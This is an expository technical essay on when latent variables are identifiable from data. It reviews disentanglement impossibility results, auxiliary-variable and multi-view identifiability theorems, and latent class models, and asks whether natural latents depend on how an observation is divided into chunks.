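A finite example shows how large the ambiguity is. An eight-sided die has faces numbered 0 to 7, all equally likely. Writing the number in binary describes each roll by three bits, and these bits are fair and independent. But so are the bits of any other scheme that gives each face its own three-bit code. There are 8! = 40,320 ways to assign the eight codes to the eight faces. Some of these differ only in the order of the bits, which can vary in 3! = 6 ways, or in which value of each bit is written as 1, which can vary in 2³ = 8 ways. Counting such variants as one description leaves

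8! / (3! × 2³) = 840.

All 840 descriptions fit the die perfectly, and the bits are equally fair and independent in each. The distribution doesn't determine even one of the bits. There are 35 ways to divide the eight faces into two groups of four, so there are 35 candidates for a fair bit, and each appears in 72 of the 840 descriptions. Someone who regards "odd or even" as an obvious feature of the die is relying on the arithmetic of the numbers painted on it, which is not part of the distribution.

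The finite case is ambiguous because the eight probabilities are equal. If they were all different, each face could be identified by its probability, and at most one of the 840 descriptions would have independent bits. Outcomes of a continuous distribution can't be identified this way, because recoding can always make the distribution uniform.

### The 2019 experiment and what followed

Despite Locatello and colleagues' theorem, learning could still succeed on real images if a method happened to favour the true factors over their scrambled versions. Such a preference is called an inductive bias. The 2019 paper tested whether six leading methods of the time had a useful bias of this kind. All were versions of the variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image into a few numbers and reconstructs the image from them. Each version adds a penalty intended to make the numbers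 correspond to separate factors.

Locatello and colleagues trained every method at six penalty strengths, with 50 random seeds, on seven data sets of small images, producing more than 12,000 models. Six scores measured how well each model separated the known factors behind the images. On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variance in the scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the seed, which often had enough effect for a run with a poor setting to outscore a run with a good one.

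The experimenters found no reliable way to recognize the runs that had scored well by luck without knowing the true factors. Quantities available during training, such as the reconstruction error, showed no consistent relation to the scores. The setting that had done best on one data set did at least as well on another as a randomly chosen setting in only 59.3% of trials. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, extended the study to more than 14,000 models and eight data sets and reached the same main conclusions. They also found that a representation sometimes counted as disentangled by one score but not by another.

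The experiment is now mainly of historical interest. It tested small networks from 2017 and 2018, mostly on artificial images, and provides little evidence about what larger models learn. In a secondary result, the 2019 study found no evidence that disentangled representations let a system learn new tasks from fewer examples, but the 2020 commentary cites newer studies in which such representations helped with fairness and abstract visual reasoning. The theorem still holds, and researchers have mainly responded by changing the problem so that the learner gets more than a sample from one distribution.

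### Adding an auxiliary variable

Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner's version of ICA adds a second observed variable u, called an auxiliary variable. In the example of the two voices, u could be the minute in which each sound was recorded. The voices need not be independent overall, but they must be independent given u. For latents s1, …, sn this means that

log p(s | u) = q1(s1, u) + … + qn(sn, u),

where each function qi involves only one latent. The mixing function f must be the same for every value of u.

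The benefit comes from comparing different values of u. The density of the data at a point x is the density of the latents that produced it, multiplied by a factor for how much f stretches or squeezes the space around that point. This factor does not depend on u, so it cancels when one compares the density under u with the density under some reference value u0:

log p(x | u) − log p(x | u0) = Σ [qi(si, u) − qi(si, u0)].

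We can estimate the left side from data, and recoding x does not change it. This is how auxiliary variables avoid the problem of the previous pages. Recoding can make any one continuous distribution uniform, but it cannot make two different ones uniform at the same time, because recoding preserves their ratio. The right side is a sum in which each term involves only one latent. Any alternative set of latents y1, …, yn would also have to split the same quantity into single-latent terms for every value of u.

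That is very hard for scrambled latents to do. Take two different rival latents, yj and yk, and differentiate both expressions for the ratio with respect to each of them in turn. The rival's expression becomes zero, because none of its terms contains both yj and yk. The original expression must then be zero as well:

0 = Σ [ai(u) · (∂si/∂yj)(∂si/∂yk) + bi(u) · ∂²si/∂yj∂yk].

Here bi and ai are the first and second derivatives of qi(si, u) − qi(si, u0) with respect to si. At any given point, the equation has 2n unknowns, the n products and the n mixed derivatives, none of which depends on u. Each value of u other than u0 gives one linear equation in these unknowns. If 2n such values give linearly independent equations, all the unknowns must be zero. Then no si can depend on both yj and yk, so each true latent is a function of a single rival latent.

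The theorem therefore assumes variability, meaning that the auxiliary variable u must affect the latents strongly and in sufficiently different ways. This requires 2n + 1 suitable values of u, or five for two voices. With variability, smoothness and invertibility, the data determine each latent up to its order in the list and an invertible change of scale. Hyvärinen and colleagues write that variability is the only one of their assumptions that is clearly not weak or natural.

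They estimate the latents by training a classifier to distinguish genuine pairs of a data point x and a value of u from pairs in which the values of u have been shuffled. The best possible classifier depends on a ratio of densities in which the stretching factor again cancels. If the classifier must compute its output from separate features of x, each combined with u separately, those features converge to the true latents as the amount of data grows.

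### How much the latents must vary

The die shows what sufficient variation means. Suppose someone rolls it in two environments. In the first, all faces are equally likely. In the second, the true bits are still independent, but some are biased. A description remains a candidate if its three bits are independent in both environments.

| Probability that each true bit is 1 in the second environment | Descriptions that survive |
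|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 840 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.8 | 72 |
| 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 6 |
| 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 | 1 |

If only one bit changes, that bit is identified, but the other two remain as ambiguous as before. If all three change in the same way, six descriptions still fit. A single description remains only when the bits change by different amounts.

Khemakhem and colleagues treat the continuous case in which each of n latents, given u, follows a distribution from an exponential family, such as the normal distributions. If k parameters of each latent's distribution depend on u, then nk + 1 suitable values of u are enough to recover the latents up to a linear mixture of fixed functions of each one. In most cases, further mild conditions remove the mixture.

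If both voices are normally distributed around zero, with a loudness (standard deviation) that changes from minute to minute, then n = 2 and k = 1, so three minutes are enough. For example, both people could speak quietly in one minute, the first louder in another, and the second louder in a third. The method fails if the two voices are always as loud as each other, even if their shared loudness changes. Two independent normal variables with equal variances remain independent after a rotation, so a rotated mixture of the voices would fit every minute equally well. The method also fails if u changes only the means of normal latents. Khemakhem and colleagues prove that a linear mixture then always remains.

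They also tested the theory on artificial data, with five latents and 40 time segments of 1000 points each. A variational autoencoder that used the segment label recovered latents whose average correlation with the true ones was above 0.95. An ordinary variational autoencoder and two of the methods from the 2019 experiment failed to recover them. In another test, where one observed coordinate was enough to reveal the segment, an earlier classifier-based method classified the data accurately without separating the latents.

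The theory has limits besides the need for variation. Khemakhem and colleagues withdrew their claim that it also covers discrete observations after finding an error in that part of the proof. The guarantees also assume unlimited data. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) points out that neither of the two founding papers explains how large a sample to collect. *On Finite-Sample Identifiability of Contrastive Learning-Based Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2022) had begun to analyse the classifier method with limited data.

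An auxiliary variable must also satisfy the independence requirement, and Hyvärinen and colleagues warn that many choices do not. A function of x itself, for example, is easy to compute but can violate the requirement. Suppose the first microphone records the sum of two independent voices, and let u be that recording. Given the sum, each voice determines the other, so they are no longer independent. Splitting off part of the data and using it as an auxiliary variable therefore does not work in general.

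### Time, environments and interventions

Many kinds of data fit this form. In a time series, u can be the time itself or the number of the segment to which a data point belongs, and the distributions of the latents must then change over time. u can also be the previous observation, in which case each latent must depend only on its own past and be independent of the others given the previous moment. Each case had its own theory before Hyvärinen and colleagues combined them. They also suggest using class labels, the sound or text that accompanies an image, or the stimulus a subject saw during a brain scan. A second view of the same scene also works, and is the case closest to a division into chunks.

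The variable u can also label an environment. If several laboratories run the same experiment, for example, u can be the name of the laboratory. The latents may have a different distribution in each laboratory, but the instruments must turn latents into data in the same way in all of them. An intervention, in which an experimenter changes the mechanism behind one latent, also creates a new environment in this sense.

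*Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning* (Reizinger, Guo and colleagues, 2024) gives a common account of such cases. Its central concept is exchangeability. A sequence of observations is exchangeable if reordering it does not change its probability. Bruno de Finetti proved that an infinite exchangeable sequence behaves as if someone first drew a hidden parameter θ and then drew each observation independently from a distribution that depends on θ. In Carol's coin flips, θ is the coin's bias. In data from several environments, each environment has its own θ. If θ is the same in all of them, the observations are independent draws from one distribution, and the impossibility theorems apply.

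Reizinger and colleagues prove that the variability condition of one widely used auxiliary-variable method, which takes time segments as u, cannot hold if θ is constant. They find the same pattern in causal discovery, which asks which observed variables cause which others. For two variables without a hidden common cause, the causal direction can be identified if either the distribution of the cause or the mechanism that produces the effect varies between environments. They also show that the segment method has a counterpart in which the latents keep one distribution and the way they produce the data varies. They compare this to examining one patient with several diagnostic methods instead of several patients with different conditions.

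On this account, the extra information is which observations belong together. Pooling the data from all the laboratories and discarding the labels preserves every measurement but leaves a sample from a single distribution. It is then impossible to compare the laboratories, and the latents are no longer identifiable without further assumptions.

### What must stay the same

While the auxiliary-variable theorems rely on what changes with u, many other methods rely on what stays the same. *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle* (Yao, Rancati et al., 2024) derives 30 earlier identifiability results from one theorem about such invariances. The theorem assumes that each observable comes from its own set of latents, and that some property of a group of those latents is the same across at least two observables. The property can be the exact value of the shared latents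 for two photographs of one scene, or their distribution for two environments. For a time series with interventions on some latents, it can be the rule by which the other latents depend on the previous time step.

The theorem requires encoders, functions that compute a representation from each observable. The selected part of the representation must have the invariant property and retain all the information in the invariant latents. That part then identifies the invariant latents as a block, up to an invertible function. To exclude false invariances, the theorem also requires that any function that depends on a latent outside the group break the property. Latents outside every invariant group are generally not identifiable, though they may be when they are independent of the invariant ones and the encoder preserves all the information in the data.

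The property need not have a causal meaning. Yao and colleagues showed this by simulating a chain in which z1 influences z2 and z2 influences z3, then changing the distribution of z2 while keeping those of z1 and z3 fixed. No real intervention could do this, because z3 would respond to the new values of z2. A standard method for interventional data still recovered z1 and z3 well, with R² values (the share of variance explained) of 0.86 and 0.87, but the value for z2 was only 0.07. Learning which latent variables cause which is a separate task, and Yao and colleagues note that it often requires causal assumptions such as interventions.

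Their theorem assumes that the researcher knows which observables share each invariance, but not necessarily its exact form. They call this a standard assumption and compare it to knowing that two views come from partly overlapping latents. Both are knowledge about how the data are grouped, which the distribution of one undivided observation does not contain.

Neither framework covers the whole field. Yao and colleagues state that theirs does not directly include proofs based on auxiliary variables, and leave discrete latents and limited data for later work. Reizinger and colleagues include auxiliary variables, but observe that it is often unclear from identifiability conditions how to obtain sufficiently varied data or how to measure whether the data are varied enough.

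### Identification without an auxiliary variable

The impossibility theorems assume that f can be almost any function. *Identifiability of deep generative models without auxiliary information* (Kivva, Rajendran and colleagues, 2022) shows that restricting f and the distribution of the latents can replace a second variable. The latents follow a Gaussian mixture, so each draw comes from one of several normal distributions. The function f is piecewise affine, meaning that the latent space is divided into regions and f is linear plus a constant within each. Many common neural networks compute such functions. The researcher does not need to know how many normal distributions there are, and the latents may depend on one another.

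The distribution of x alone then determines the distribution of the latents up to an affine transformation, which can stretch, rotate and shift them but not bend them. Under stronger assumptions, it also determines f, and then leaves only the order, scale and origin of the individual latents undetermined. Under the strongest assumptions, it also determines the hidden variable that selects the normal distribution for each draw. This variable plays the role of u, but nobody has to observe it.

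The result is consistent with the theorem of Locatello and colleagues. Their function T usually bends the latent space, and a bent Gaussian mixture is generally not a Gaussian mixture, so Bob's model falls outside the permitted class. When the latents are independent standard normals, T is a rotation. Bob's model is then permitted, and the rotation is one of the affine ambiguities that the result allows. The die offers a rough analogy. If we start from the binary digits and permit only new bits that record whether the sum of some chosen digits is odd, the 840 descriptions are reduced to 28 without a second environment.

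An assumption about the form of a model can therefore be side information, just as a label or a second recording can. Kivva and colleagues note that their class of models can approximate any distribution as closely as one likes, but this flexibility also makes their result fragile. Approximating Bob's bent latents by a Gaussian mixture and his mixing function by a piecewise affine one gives a permitted model. Its predictions can be as close to Alice's as one likes, even though its latents are not close to any affine transformation of hers. The theorem distinguishes the two models only because their predictions are not exactly equal, and a finite sample may not reveal the difference.

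## Whether a division into chunks is the same kind of side information

The charge that natural latents conceal their crucial assumption in the division amounts to a short argument.

1. The distribution of an undivided observation does not determine the latents behind it.
2. Every known way around this result either adds a second observed variable or restricts the class of models.
3. A division into chunks supplies a second observed variable.
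4. Natural latents are therefore no exception to the impossibility theorems, and the division is their side information.

The conclusion holds up, but some of the premises need repair, and repairing them shows which causal methods natural latents resemble.

### What an undivided distribution singles out

As the lamp and ball examples showed, the impossibility theorems matter whenever a latent keeps only part of the information in X, as a natural latent normally does. The newspaper's issue, for example, leaves out the serial numbers.

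By the earlier symmetry argument, the distribution of an undivided, continuous X does not single out any such part. If it singled out a latent that determines whether X lies in one particular set of probability one half, that latent would have to determine this for every such set, and therefore determine X itself. Up to relabelling, the only latents the distribution singles out are a constant and X itself.

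### A causal theorem that relies on grouping

Some causal researchers already use a division as their main identifying assumption. Morioka and Hyvärinen (2023), in *Causal Representation Learning Made Identifiable by Grouping of Observational Variables*, assume that the observed variables fall into M known groups. Each group of observations comes from its own group of latents through its own unknown invertible function:

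x¹ = f¹(s¹), …, xᴹ = fᴹ(sᴹ).

Latents in different groups may influence one another in pairs. In one example, measurements on a single cell form three groups: DNA accessibility, gene activity and protein levels. The learner gets no labels, interventions or time series.

The number of groups determines how hard the problem is. With one group, it is the general problem of causal representation learning, which has no unique solution without further assumptions. With as many groups as latents, each group shows one latent on an unknown scale, and it remains only to find which latents cause which. Between these extremes, Morioka and Hyvärinen prove that the data determine every latent up to order and an invertible change of scale. Their proof requires each latent to have a sufficiently distinctive pattern of links to latents in other groups, and the function that describes these links to be asymmetric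 and fairly complex. If a group fails the condition on links, the theorem does not guarantee that its latents can be identified.

Morioka and Hyvärinen present the grouping as a weak constraint that makes supervision unnecessary, and they cite several recent papers that take the same approach. The grouping still counts as side information by the definition used here, because the distribution of an undivided x does not contain it.

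The second premise is misleading because it presents restricting the class of models and adding a variable as alternatives. Restricting the class can be enough, as the theorem about Gaussian mixtures showed, but most theorems that add a variable also restrict the class. Morioka and Hyvärinen need both the groups and the conditions on the links. Wentworth and Lorell likewise need both the chunks and the restriction to latents that mediate between them or are redundant across them.

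### Labels as part of a larger observation

The third premise looks doubtful at first, because dividing X into X1 and X2 adds no measurement, while a time stamp or the name of a laboratory seems to add something to X.

This difference disappears once we treat the data and the label as one observation. Let W be the pair (x, u), where x is a recording of two voices and u is the minute it was made. Suppose someone receives W as a single long number, with the digits of the recording and the time shuffled together in an unknown way. They have all the data, but W is now an undivided continuous observation, so its distribution singles out no function of W except the trivial ones, a constant and W itself. They can use the auxiliary-variable theorem only if they know which function of W is the recording and which is the time. An auxiliary variable is therefore one part of a division, and so is a second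 view.

The converse is false, because a chunk generally cannot serve as the auxiliary variable u in the earlier theorem. That theorem applies to latents that still vary, with a smooth density, once u is known. A redund is a function of X2, so it is fixed once X2 is known. The results most similar to those on natural latents are therefore theorems about several views of the same thing.

### Two photographs of one scene

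Many image-recognition systems learn from pairs of images that a program makes from one original, for example by cropping it or changing its colours. They learn to give both versions similar representations. In *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021) asked what such systems can recover.

They divide the latents into content c, which both views share exactly, and style s, which may change. The two views are

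x = f(c, s) and x̃ = f(c, s̃).

The function f must be smooth and invertible, with a smooth inverse. The latents must have a smooth density that is positive almost everywhere, but they may depend on one another, and content may influence style. Every style variable must have some chance of changing, and when it changes, every sufficiently small change must be possible.

Suppose a smooth, invertible encoder has as many designated outputs as there are content variables, and these outputs always agree on the two views. Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that the designated outputs and the content then determine each other. In the earlier example of a lamp and a ball, let the lamp's brightness be the content and the ball's position the style. If the designated output depended on the ball's position, then in some scenes a small shift of the ball would change it. Such shifts happen with positive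 probability while the brightness stays fixed, so the output would sometimes differ between the two views. The output therefore depends only on the brightness, and because the encoder is invertible, it keeps all the information about the brightness.

Practical systems rarely have invertible encoders, so von Kügelgen and colleagues also prove a version without that requirement. The encoder's outputs must agree on the two views and have the greatest possible entropy. The proof uses Darmois's construction, which is also the source of the spurious solutions to nonlinear ICA. Applied to the content alone, the construction gives outputs that agree exactly and are uniformly distributed, so an encoder can meet both conditions at once.

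### Shared content without mediation

An encoder output that agrees on both views is a redund, since either view alone is enough to compute it. The two-view theorem therefore shows that the content is the largest redund, at least among smooth functions. Multi-view researchers have themselves made the connection to Gács–Körner common information. *Gacs-Korner Common Information Variational Autoencoder* (2022) describes how to approximate the largest common factor of two views from high-dimensional data. *Towards the Generalization of Multi-view Learning* (2025) states the many-view version with the condition H(C|X⁽ʲ⁾) = 0 for each view j, which is the redundancy condition.

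But the content need not be a mediator. Von Kügelgen and colleagues let the new style depend on the old one, and some style variables may stay the same from one view to the next. They note that some related work assumes the views are approximately independent given the content, which does not hold in their setting. Suppose the ball's position has a standard normal distribution, and the second photograph shifts the ball by an independent standard normal amount. The two positions then share half a bit of information that the lamp's brightness does not explain. A smooth natural latent would have to be equivalent to the brightness. Since the brightness does not mediate, no smooth natural latent exists.

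The theorem recovers the brightness anyway. Alice can also translate it, since every mediator determines every redund. If Bob's latent makes the two photographs independent, it must determine the brightness, though it must also contain information about the ball. Redundancy alone therefore gives Alice this guarantee. Mediation ensures that her latent also explains all the dependence between the chunks.

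*Gacs-Korner Common Information Variational Autoencoder* gives the example of animals with two eyes, which provide different but highly correlated views of the same objects. But real eyes are noisy, and *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (2026) notes that the Gács–Körner quantity "is blind to any probabilistic common information". The two-view theorem has the same weakness, because it assumes the content is exactly equal in both views. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem, by contrast, has an approximate version with explicit errors.

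### The 2021 experiments

Von Kügelgen and colleagues first tested the theorem on artificial data with five content variables and five style variables. They used R², the share of variance explained, to measure how well the learned representation predicted each group.

| Simulated data | Content | Style |
|---|---|---|
| Independent latents, all styles change | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| Independent latents, each style changes with probability 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.06 |
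| The same, with correlations within content and within style | 0.98 | 0.37 |
| The same, with content also influencing style | 0.99 | 0.80 |

If content influences style, even a perfect copy of the content predicts the style to some extent, so the high style score in the last row does not mean the method failed.

They then rendered images of seven kinds of object under varying positions, rotations and colours. When they made the second view by changing the latents directly, a linear classifier could always read the kind of object from the learned representation. Ordinary image transformations gave less predictable results: the classifier scored 0.42 with colour distortion alone, 0.14 with small crops alone (no better than chance), and 1.00 with both. The background's hue could be recovered almost perfectly after training with crops, but not after training with colour distortion.

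The networks were small and the images artificial, so the numbers are mainly of historical interest. But they illustrate that the recovered content is whatever the two views happen to share, which follows from the theorem regardless of network size. Von Kügelgen and colleagues write that people usually design the transformations from their knowledge of the domain, and that this "arguably constitutes a form of weak supervision".

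### Views that share only some latents

An X-ray, an MRI scan and a blood test each reveal something different about a patient's health. *Multi-View Causal Representation Learning with Partial Observability* (Yao, Xu and colleagues, 2023) extends the two-view theorem to any number of views like these. Each view depends on only some of the latents, through its own smooth, invertible function, and the latents may influence one another.

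Their main example has six latents and four views.

| View | Latents it depends on |
|---|---|
| 1 | z1, z2, z3, z4, z5 |
| 2 | z1, z2, z3, z5, z6 |
| 3 | z1, z2, z3, z4, z6 |
| 4 | z1, z2, z4, z5, z6 |

The theorem recovers the latents common to any chosen set of views as one block. Views 1 and 2 give the block (z1, z2, z3, z5), and views 1 and 3 give (z1, z2, z3, z4). The intersection of two recovered blocks is also recoverable, which here gives (z1, z2, z3). Subtracting one block from another requires independence. For example, the method can separate z3 from (z1, z2) if z3 is independent of them. It can't separate z1 from z2, because every view contains both.

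If all six latents are independent, the block shared by views 1 and 2 is an exact natural latent over those two views. Either view determines the block, and the remaining latents, z4 in view 1 and z6 in view 2, are independent. The multi-view theorem and the natural-latent theorem then recover the same block. If z4 influences z6, the block is still a redund but no longer a mediator.

The four views together have no comparable natural latent, even when the latents are independent. The largest redund is (z1, z2), but it does not mediate between the views, because views 1 and 2 also share z3 and z5. By comparing different sets of views, Yao and colleagues recover structure that a single natural latent over all the chunks could not represent.

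### The assumptions side by side

| | von Kügelgen and colleagues | Yao and colleagues | Wentworth and Lorell |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the learner receives | Pairs of views | Two or more views | The distribution of two or more chunks |
| How latents produce data | One smooth, invertible function | A smooth, invertible function for each view | No assumption |
| What must exist | Content that is exactly equal in both views | Latents that several views share exactly | A latent that is both a mediator and a redund |
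| Independence given the shared latent | Not required | Not required | Required |
| What the theorem recovers | The content, as one block | One block for each set of views | The natural latent, as one block |

The causal theorems need an assumption about how the latents produce the data only because they establish a further result, so the absence of that assumption favours natural latents less than it seems to. Any two chunks have a largest redund, because any two redunds taken together form another redund, and it is unique up to relabelling. This uniqueness requires only the division. Von Kügelgen and colleagues assume that f is smooth and invertible to show that the largest redund is the content of the process that generated the images. Wentworth and Lorell do not try to show this, so they do not need the assumption.

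The causal theorems assume that exactly shared latents exist, and natural latents also require mediation. An advantage of natural latents is that anyone who knows the distribution of the chunks can check whether one exists. By contrast, knowing the distribution of the images is not enough to tell whether the latents of the true process had a positive density.

### Independence without redundancy

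Statisticians have long studied latents that only mediate. A latent class model assumes that each individual belongs to one of r hidden classes and that the observed variables are independent within each class, as symptoms might be given a disease. *Blessing of dependence* (2022) reports that for decades researchers could not establish the identifiability of these models, despite their popularity.

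The two clerks, whose records of a fair coin flip agree nine times in ten, show why two chunks are not enough. Suppose each clerk copies a hidden fair bit, and the clerks make errors independently with probabilities e1 and e2. Their records agree nine times in ten exactly when

(1 − 2e1)(1 − 2e2) = 0.8.

Both clerks could err about 5.3% of the time. Or the first clerk could make no errors and the second could err 10% of the time, in which case the hidden bit is the first clerk's record. There are infinitely many other solutions. In every solution the hidden bit mediates between the records, and all the solutions fit the records equally well.

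Now add a third clerk who copies the same bit, and suppose that every pair of clerks agrees nine times in ten. There is one such equation for each pair. Multiplying the two that involve the first clerk and dividing by the third gives

(1 − 2e1)² = (0.8 × 0.8) / 0.8 = 0.8.

The first clerk's error rate must therefore be about 5.3%, apart from a solution that swaps the names of the bit's two values. The first clerk's record can no longer be the hidden bit, because the other two clerks would then agree only 82% of the time.

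This example assumes that the hidden bit is fair and that errors are equally likely in both directions. Without those assumptions, a hidden bit behind two binary chunks has five parameters, one for the bit's probability and two for each chunk. The distribution of two binary chunks provides only three independent numbers. With three chunks, there are seven parameters and seven independent numbers.

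However, a model can have fewer parameters than the data provide numbers and still not be identifiable. Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2008), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, discuss an example due to the statistician Leo Goodman with three classes and four binary variables. The model has 14 parameters and the data provide 15 numbers, but the distributions the model can produce fill only 13 dimensions, so infinitely many parameter settings typically lead to the same distribution.

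Joseph Kruskal found a condition for three chunks that is sufficient. For each chunk j, list its distribution within each of the r classes. Let Ij be the largest number such that every selection of Ij distributions from the list is linearly independent. If

I1 + I2 + I3 ≥ 2r + 2,

the distribution of the chunks determines all the parameters, up to the names of the classes. For a hidden bit and three binary chunks, the condition requires that every chunk have a different distribution in each class.

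Allman and colleagues extend this result to more variables by collecting them into three groups and treating each group as one chunk. They show that r classes behind p binary variables are identifiable, except for a set of parameter values with measure zero, whenever

p ≥ 2⌈log₂ r⌉ + 1,

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Five variables are enough for four classes, and 21 are enough for 1024. They apply the same idea to a sequence of observations that depends on a changing hidden state. The past, the present and the future then serve as three chunks that are independent given the present state. For continuous variables, three are enough for any known number of classes if each variable's distributions in the different classes are linearly independent. With two variables and two classes, a two-parameter family of solutions can remain.

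### What limits the latent's size

All of these results assume that the number of classes is known, which Allman and colleagues call crucial. Without a limit on that number, Bob could use the first two clerks' records together as his latent. This latent has four values, and all three records are independent given it, but it includes each clerk's individual errors. With three binary chunks, Allman and colleagues' criterion covers at most two classes, which excludes Bob's latent. In the theory of natural latents, redundancy excludes it, because both records can't be computed from either one alone. Redundancy works with two chunks and doesn't limit how many values the latent can have, but a suitable latent exists much less often.

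The kind of agreement also differs. If Alice and Bob both explain the three records by a hidden bit, they must have the same model up to the bit's labels. But knowing the model is not enough to determine the bit's value on a given occasion. The three records disagree about 15% of the time, and when they do, the majority matches the bit with a probability of about 95%. If Alice and Bob have the same exact natural latent, they can read its value from any one chunk.

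Mediation alone can therefore yield identifiability, but the side information is still a division into chunks, now with more chunks and a limit on the size of the latent. The result would no longer hold if we scrambled values across the three records.

### Agreement and true causes

Natural latents recover one block and give no causal graph. The more ambitious results in causal representation learning go further, but the multi-view theorems also recover blocks and need further assumptions to determine which latents cause which. It seems more important that Wentworth and Lorell want latents on which agents agree, whereas causal researchers want the true latents.

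The definition of identifiability removes much of this contrast because it compares any two models in a class that have the same distribution over observables, and neither has to be true. Von Kügelgen and colleagues state one version of their theorem in almost this form. If a model satisfies their assumptions and gives the right distribution of pairs of images, its content is equivalent to the content of the true process. The proof would be the same with Bob's model in place of the true process.

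Reaching the truth also requires assuming that nature belongs to the class. Locatello and colleagues make a related distinction when they write that learning needs suitable biases in both the model and the data. The bias in the model leads the learner to a particular set of solutions, and the bias in the data makes those solutions match the process that generated the data. Alice and Bob need only the bias in the model to agree.

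The substitution also works in the other direction, with nature in Bob's place. Suppose an editor's file is the source of both copies of the newspaper and nothing else connects them. The file mediates between the copies, so the issue, which is a natural latent, must be a function of the file. Alice has therefore learned something about the true cause without assuming that her latent is that cause.

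The remaining contrast is that Alice's result goes in only one direction. Identifiability requires each latent to determine the other. Two latents that are natural over the same chunks meet this requirement, but the file may also contain discarded drafts that nobody could reconstruct from the issue. Knowing what the copies have in common also does not tell Alice which changes to the file would alter the copies.

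Even the one-way result requires the true process to make these particular chunks independent. If someone made the second copy by photocopying the first, both would show the same serial number and smudges, so the file would no longer mediate between them. The natural latent would include the serial number and the smudges, so it would not be a function of the file.

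## How much of the answer the choice of division decides

A natural latent belongs to a particular division, so another division of the same observation may have a different one. Jenner, Lang and Chan raised this as a general objection to the research behind natural latents in *Natural Abstractions* (2023). A natural abstraction is a summary that many different minds would learn to use, and Wentworth had proposed several definitions, all of which start from a list of variables. One repeatedly redraws variables at random and keeps the information that survives. Another looks for the smallest latent that makes the variables independent. A third follows information along a chain in which each variable depends on the earlier ones only through its immediate predecessor. Jenner and colleagues write that the choice of list matters because simple changes of variables can completely change which information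 is redundant.

### Two particles described in two ways

Jenner and colleagues give the example of two particles on a line, where we know that both are at positive positions or both at negative ones. Either position reveals the side, so the side is redundant information. But the centre of mass and the separation between the particles describe the pair equally well. Jenner and colleagues point out that this second description contains no redundant information, and that physicists often use both.

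The distribution determines how much of the shared information disappears. Suppose the particles have equal masses, so the centre of mass is the midpoint, and a fair coin determines the side. The particles' positions are then independent, with one of two distributions.

| Positions, once the coin has chosen the side | Chunks: the two positions | Chunks: midpoint and separation |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform between 0 and 1, or between 0 and −1 | Share 1 bit; the side is an exact natural latent | Share 0.44 bits; no exact natural latent exists |
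| Normal around 3 or −3, with standard deviation 1 | Share about 0.99 bits; the side is a natural latent with redundancy errors of about 0.006 bits | Share nothing; a constant is an exact natural latent |

In the uniform case, a midpoint near 0 or near 1 allows only a small separation, so the new chunks are still dependent. But a small separation can occur with almost any midpoint on either side, so any quantity that can be computed from either chunk alone must be constant. In the normal case, the midpoint depends on the sum of the two random errors and the separation on their difference, which are independent because this change of variables amounts to a rotation. The same particles, with the same distribution, therefore have a natural latent that carries nearly one bit under one description and no information under the other.

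### Recoding within chunks and across them

The smallest example of this kind is an error-free version of the two clerks' records, with two fair bits, X1 and X2, that are always equal. They share one bit, which is their natural latent. Replacing X2 with X1 xor X2, which is 0 if the bits are equal and 1 if they differ, makes the second chunk always 0, so the natural latent becomes a constant.

Storage software often recodes data in this way. An archive might keep the first copy of a newspaper in full and the second as a list of differences. That list contains only the second copy's serial number, which is independent of everything in the first copy. The newspaper issue is no longer a natural latent over the two stored files, although anyone can reconstruct both copies from them.

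Recoding within chunks, by contrast, never changes the natural latent. Let Y1 = g1(X1) and Y2 = g2(X2), where g1 and g2 are invertible. Y1 contains exactly the same information as X1, and Y2 the same as X2, so for any latents M and R

I(Y1;Y2|M) = I(X1;X2|M), H(R|Y1) = H(R|X1), H(R|Y2) = H(R|X2).

Renaming a chunk's values doesn't change the mediation and redundancy errors, so the exact and approximate natural latents stay the same too. For example, measuring one particle's position in feet and the other's in metres makes no difference. The latents depend only on which outcomes of X each chunk distinguishes, not on what its values are called.

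A recoding across chunks can also be harmless. Moving the first newspaper's serial number into the second chunk leaves the issue in both chunks and creates no new connection between them, so the issue remains the natural latent.

Jenner and colleagues also mention two simpler changes, copying a variable and merging several into one. Two independent bits a and b have a constant natural latent. If we add a copy of a as a third chunk, a constant no longer explains why the first and third chunks agree, and b contains no information about a, so there is no natural latent. Under the weaker condition, which requires only that the latent be computable from any two of the three chunks, a is a natural latent. Merging the first and third chunks makes the natural latent constant again.

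### Every function of X is a natural latent under some division

The fair eight-sided die shows how much a free choice of division allows. Take any of the 35 ways to split its faces into two halves of four, for example with faces 0, 1, 2 and 5 in half A and faces 3, 4, 6 and 7 in half B. Label the four faces within each half by two bits, u1 and u2, and define the chunks as

X1 = (half, u1) and X2 = (half, u2).

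The table shows which face produces each combination of chunks. Empty combinations never occur.

| | X2 = (A, 0) | X2 = (A, 1) | X2 = (B, 0) | X2 = (B, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 = (A, 0) | 0 | 1 | | |
| X1 = (A, 1) | 2 | 5 | | |
| X1 = (B, 0) | | | 3 | 4 |
| X1 = (B, 1) | | | 6 | 7 |

The two chunks together determine the face. Either chunk alone determines which half the face is in, and within each half u1 and u2 are independent fair bits, so the half is an exact natural latent that carries one bit. The same construction works for all 35 ways of splitting the faces into halves.

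Suppose Alice and Bob agree that the die is fair but choose divisions with different halves. Of the 34 halves that differ from Alice's, 18 are independent of hers, and each of the other 16 shares only 0.19 bits with it. So Alice and Bob can make identical predictions and each have an exact natural latent, even though the two latents share no information. This does not contradict Wentworth and Lorell's theorem, because Alice and Bob use different chunks.

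The general result follows directly from the definitions: a latent is an exact natural latent under some division if and only if it is a function of X. Any exact natural latent is a function of a chunk, and hence of X. Conversely, let N be any function of X, and choose the chunks

X1 = X and X2 = N.

N can be computed from either chunk. Given N, the second chunk is constant, so it is independent of the first. This holds for every distribution.

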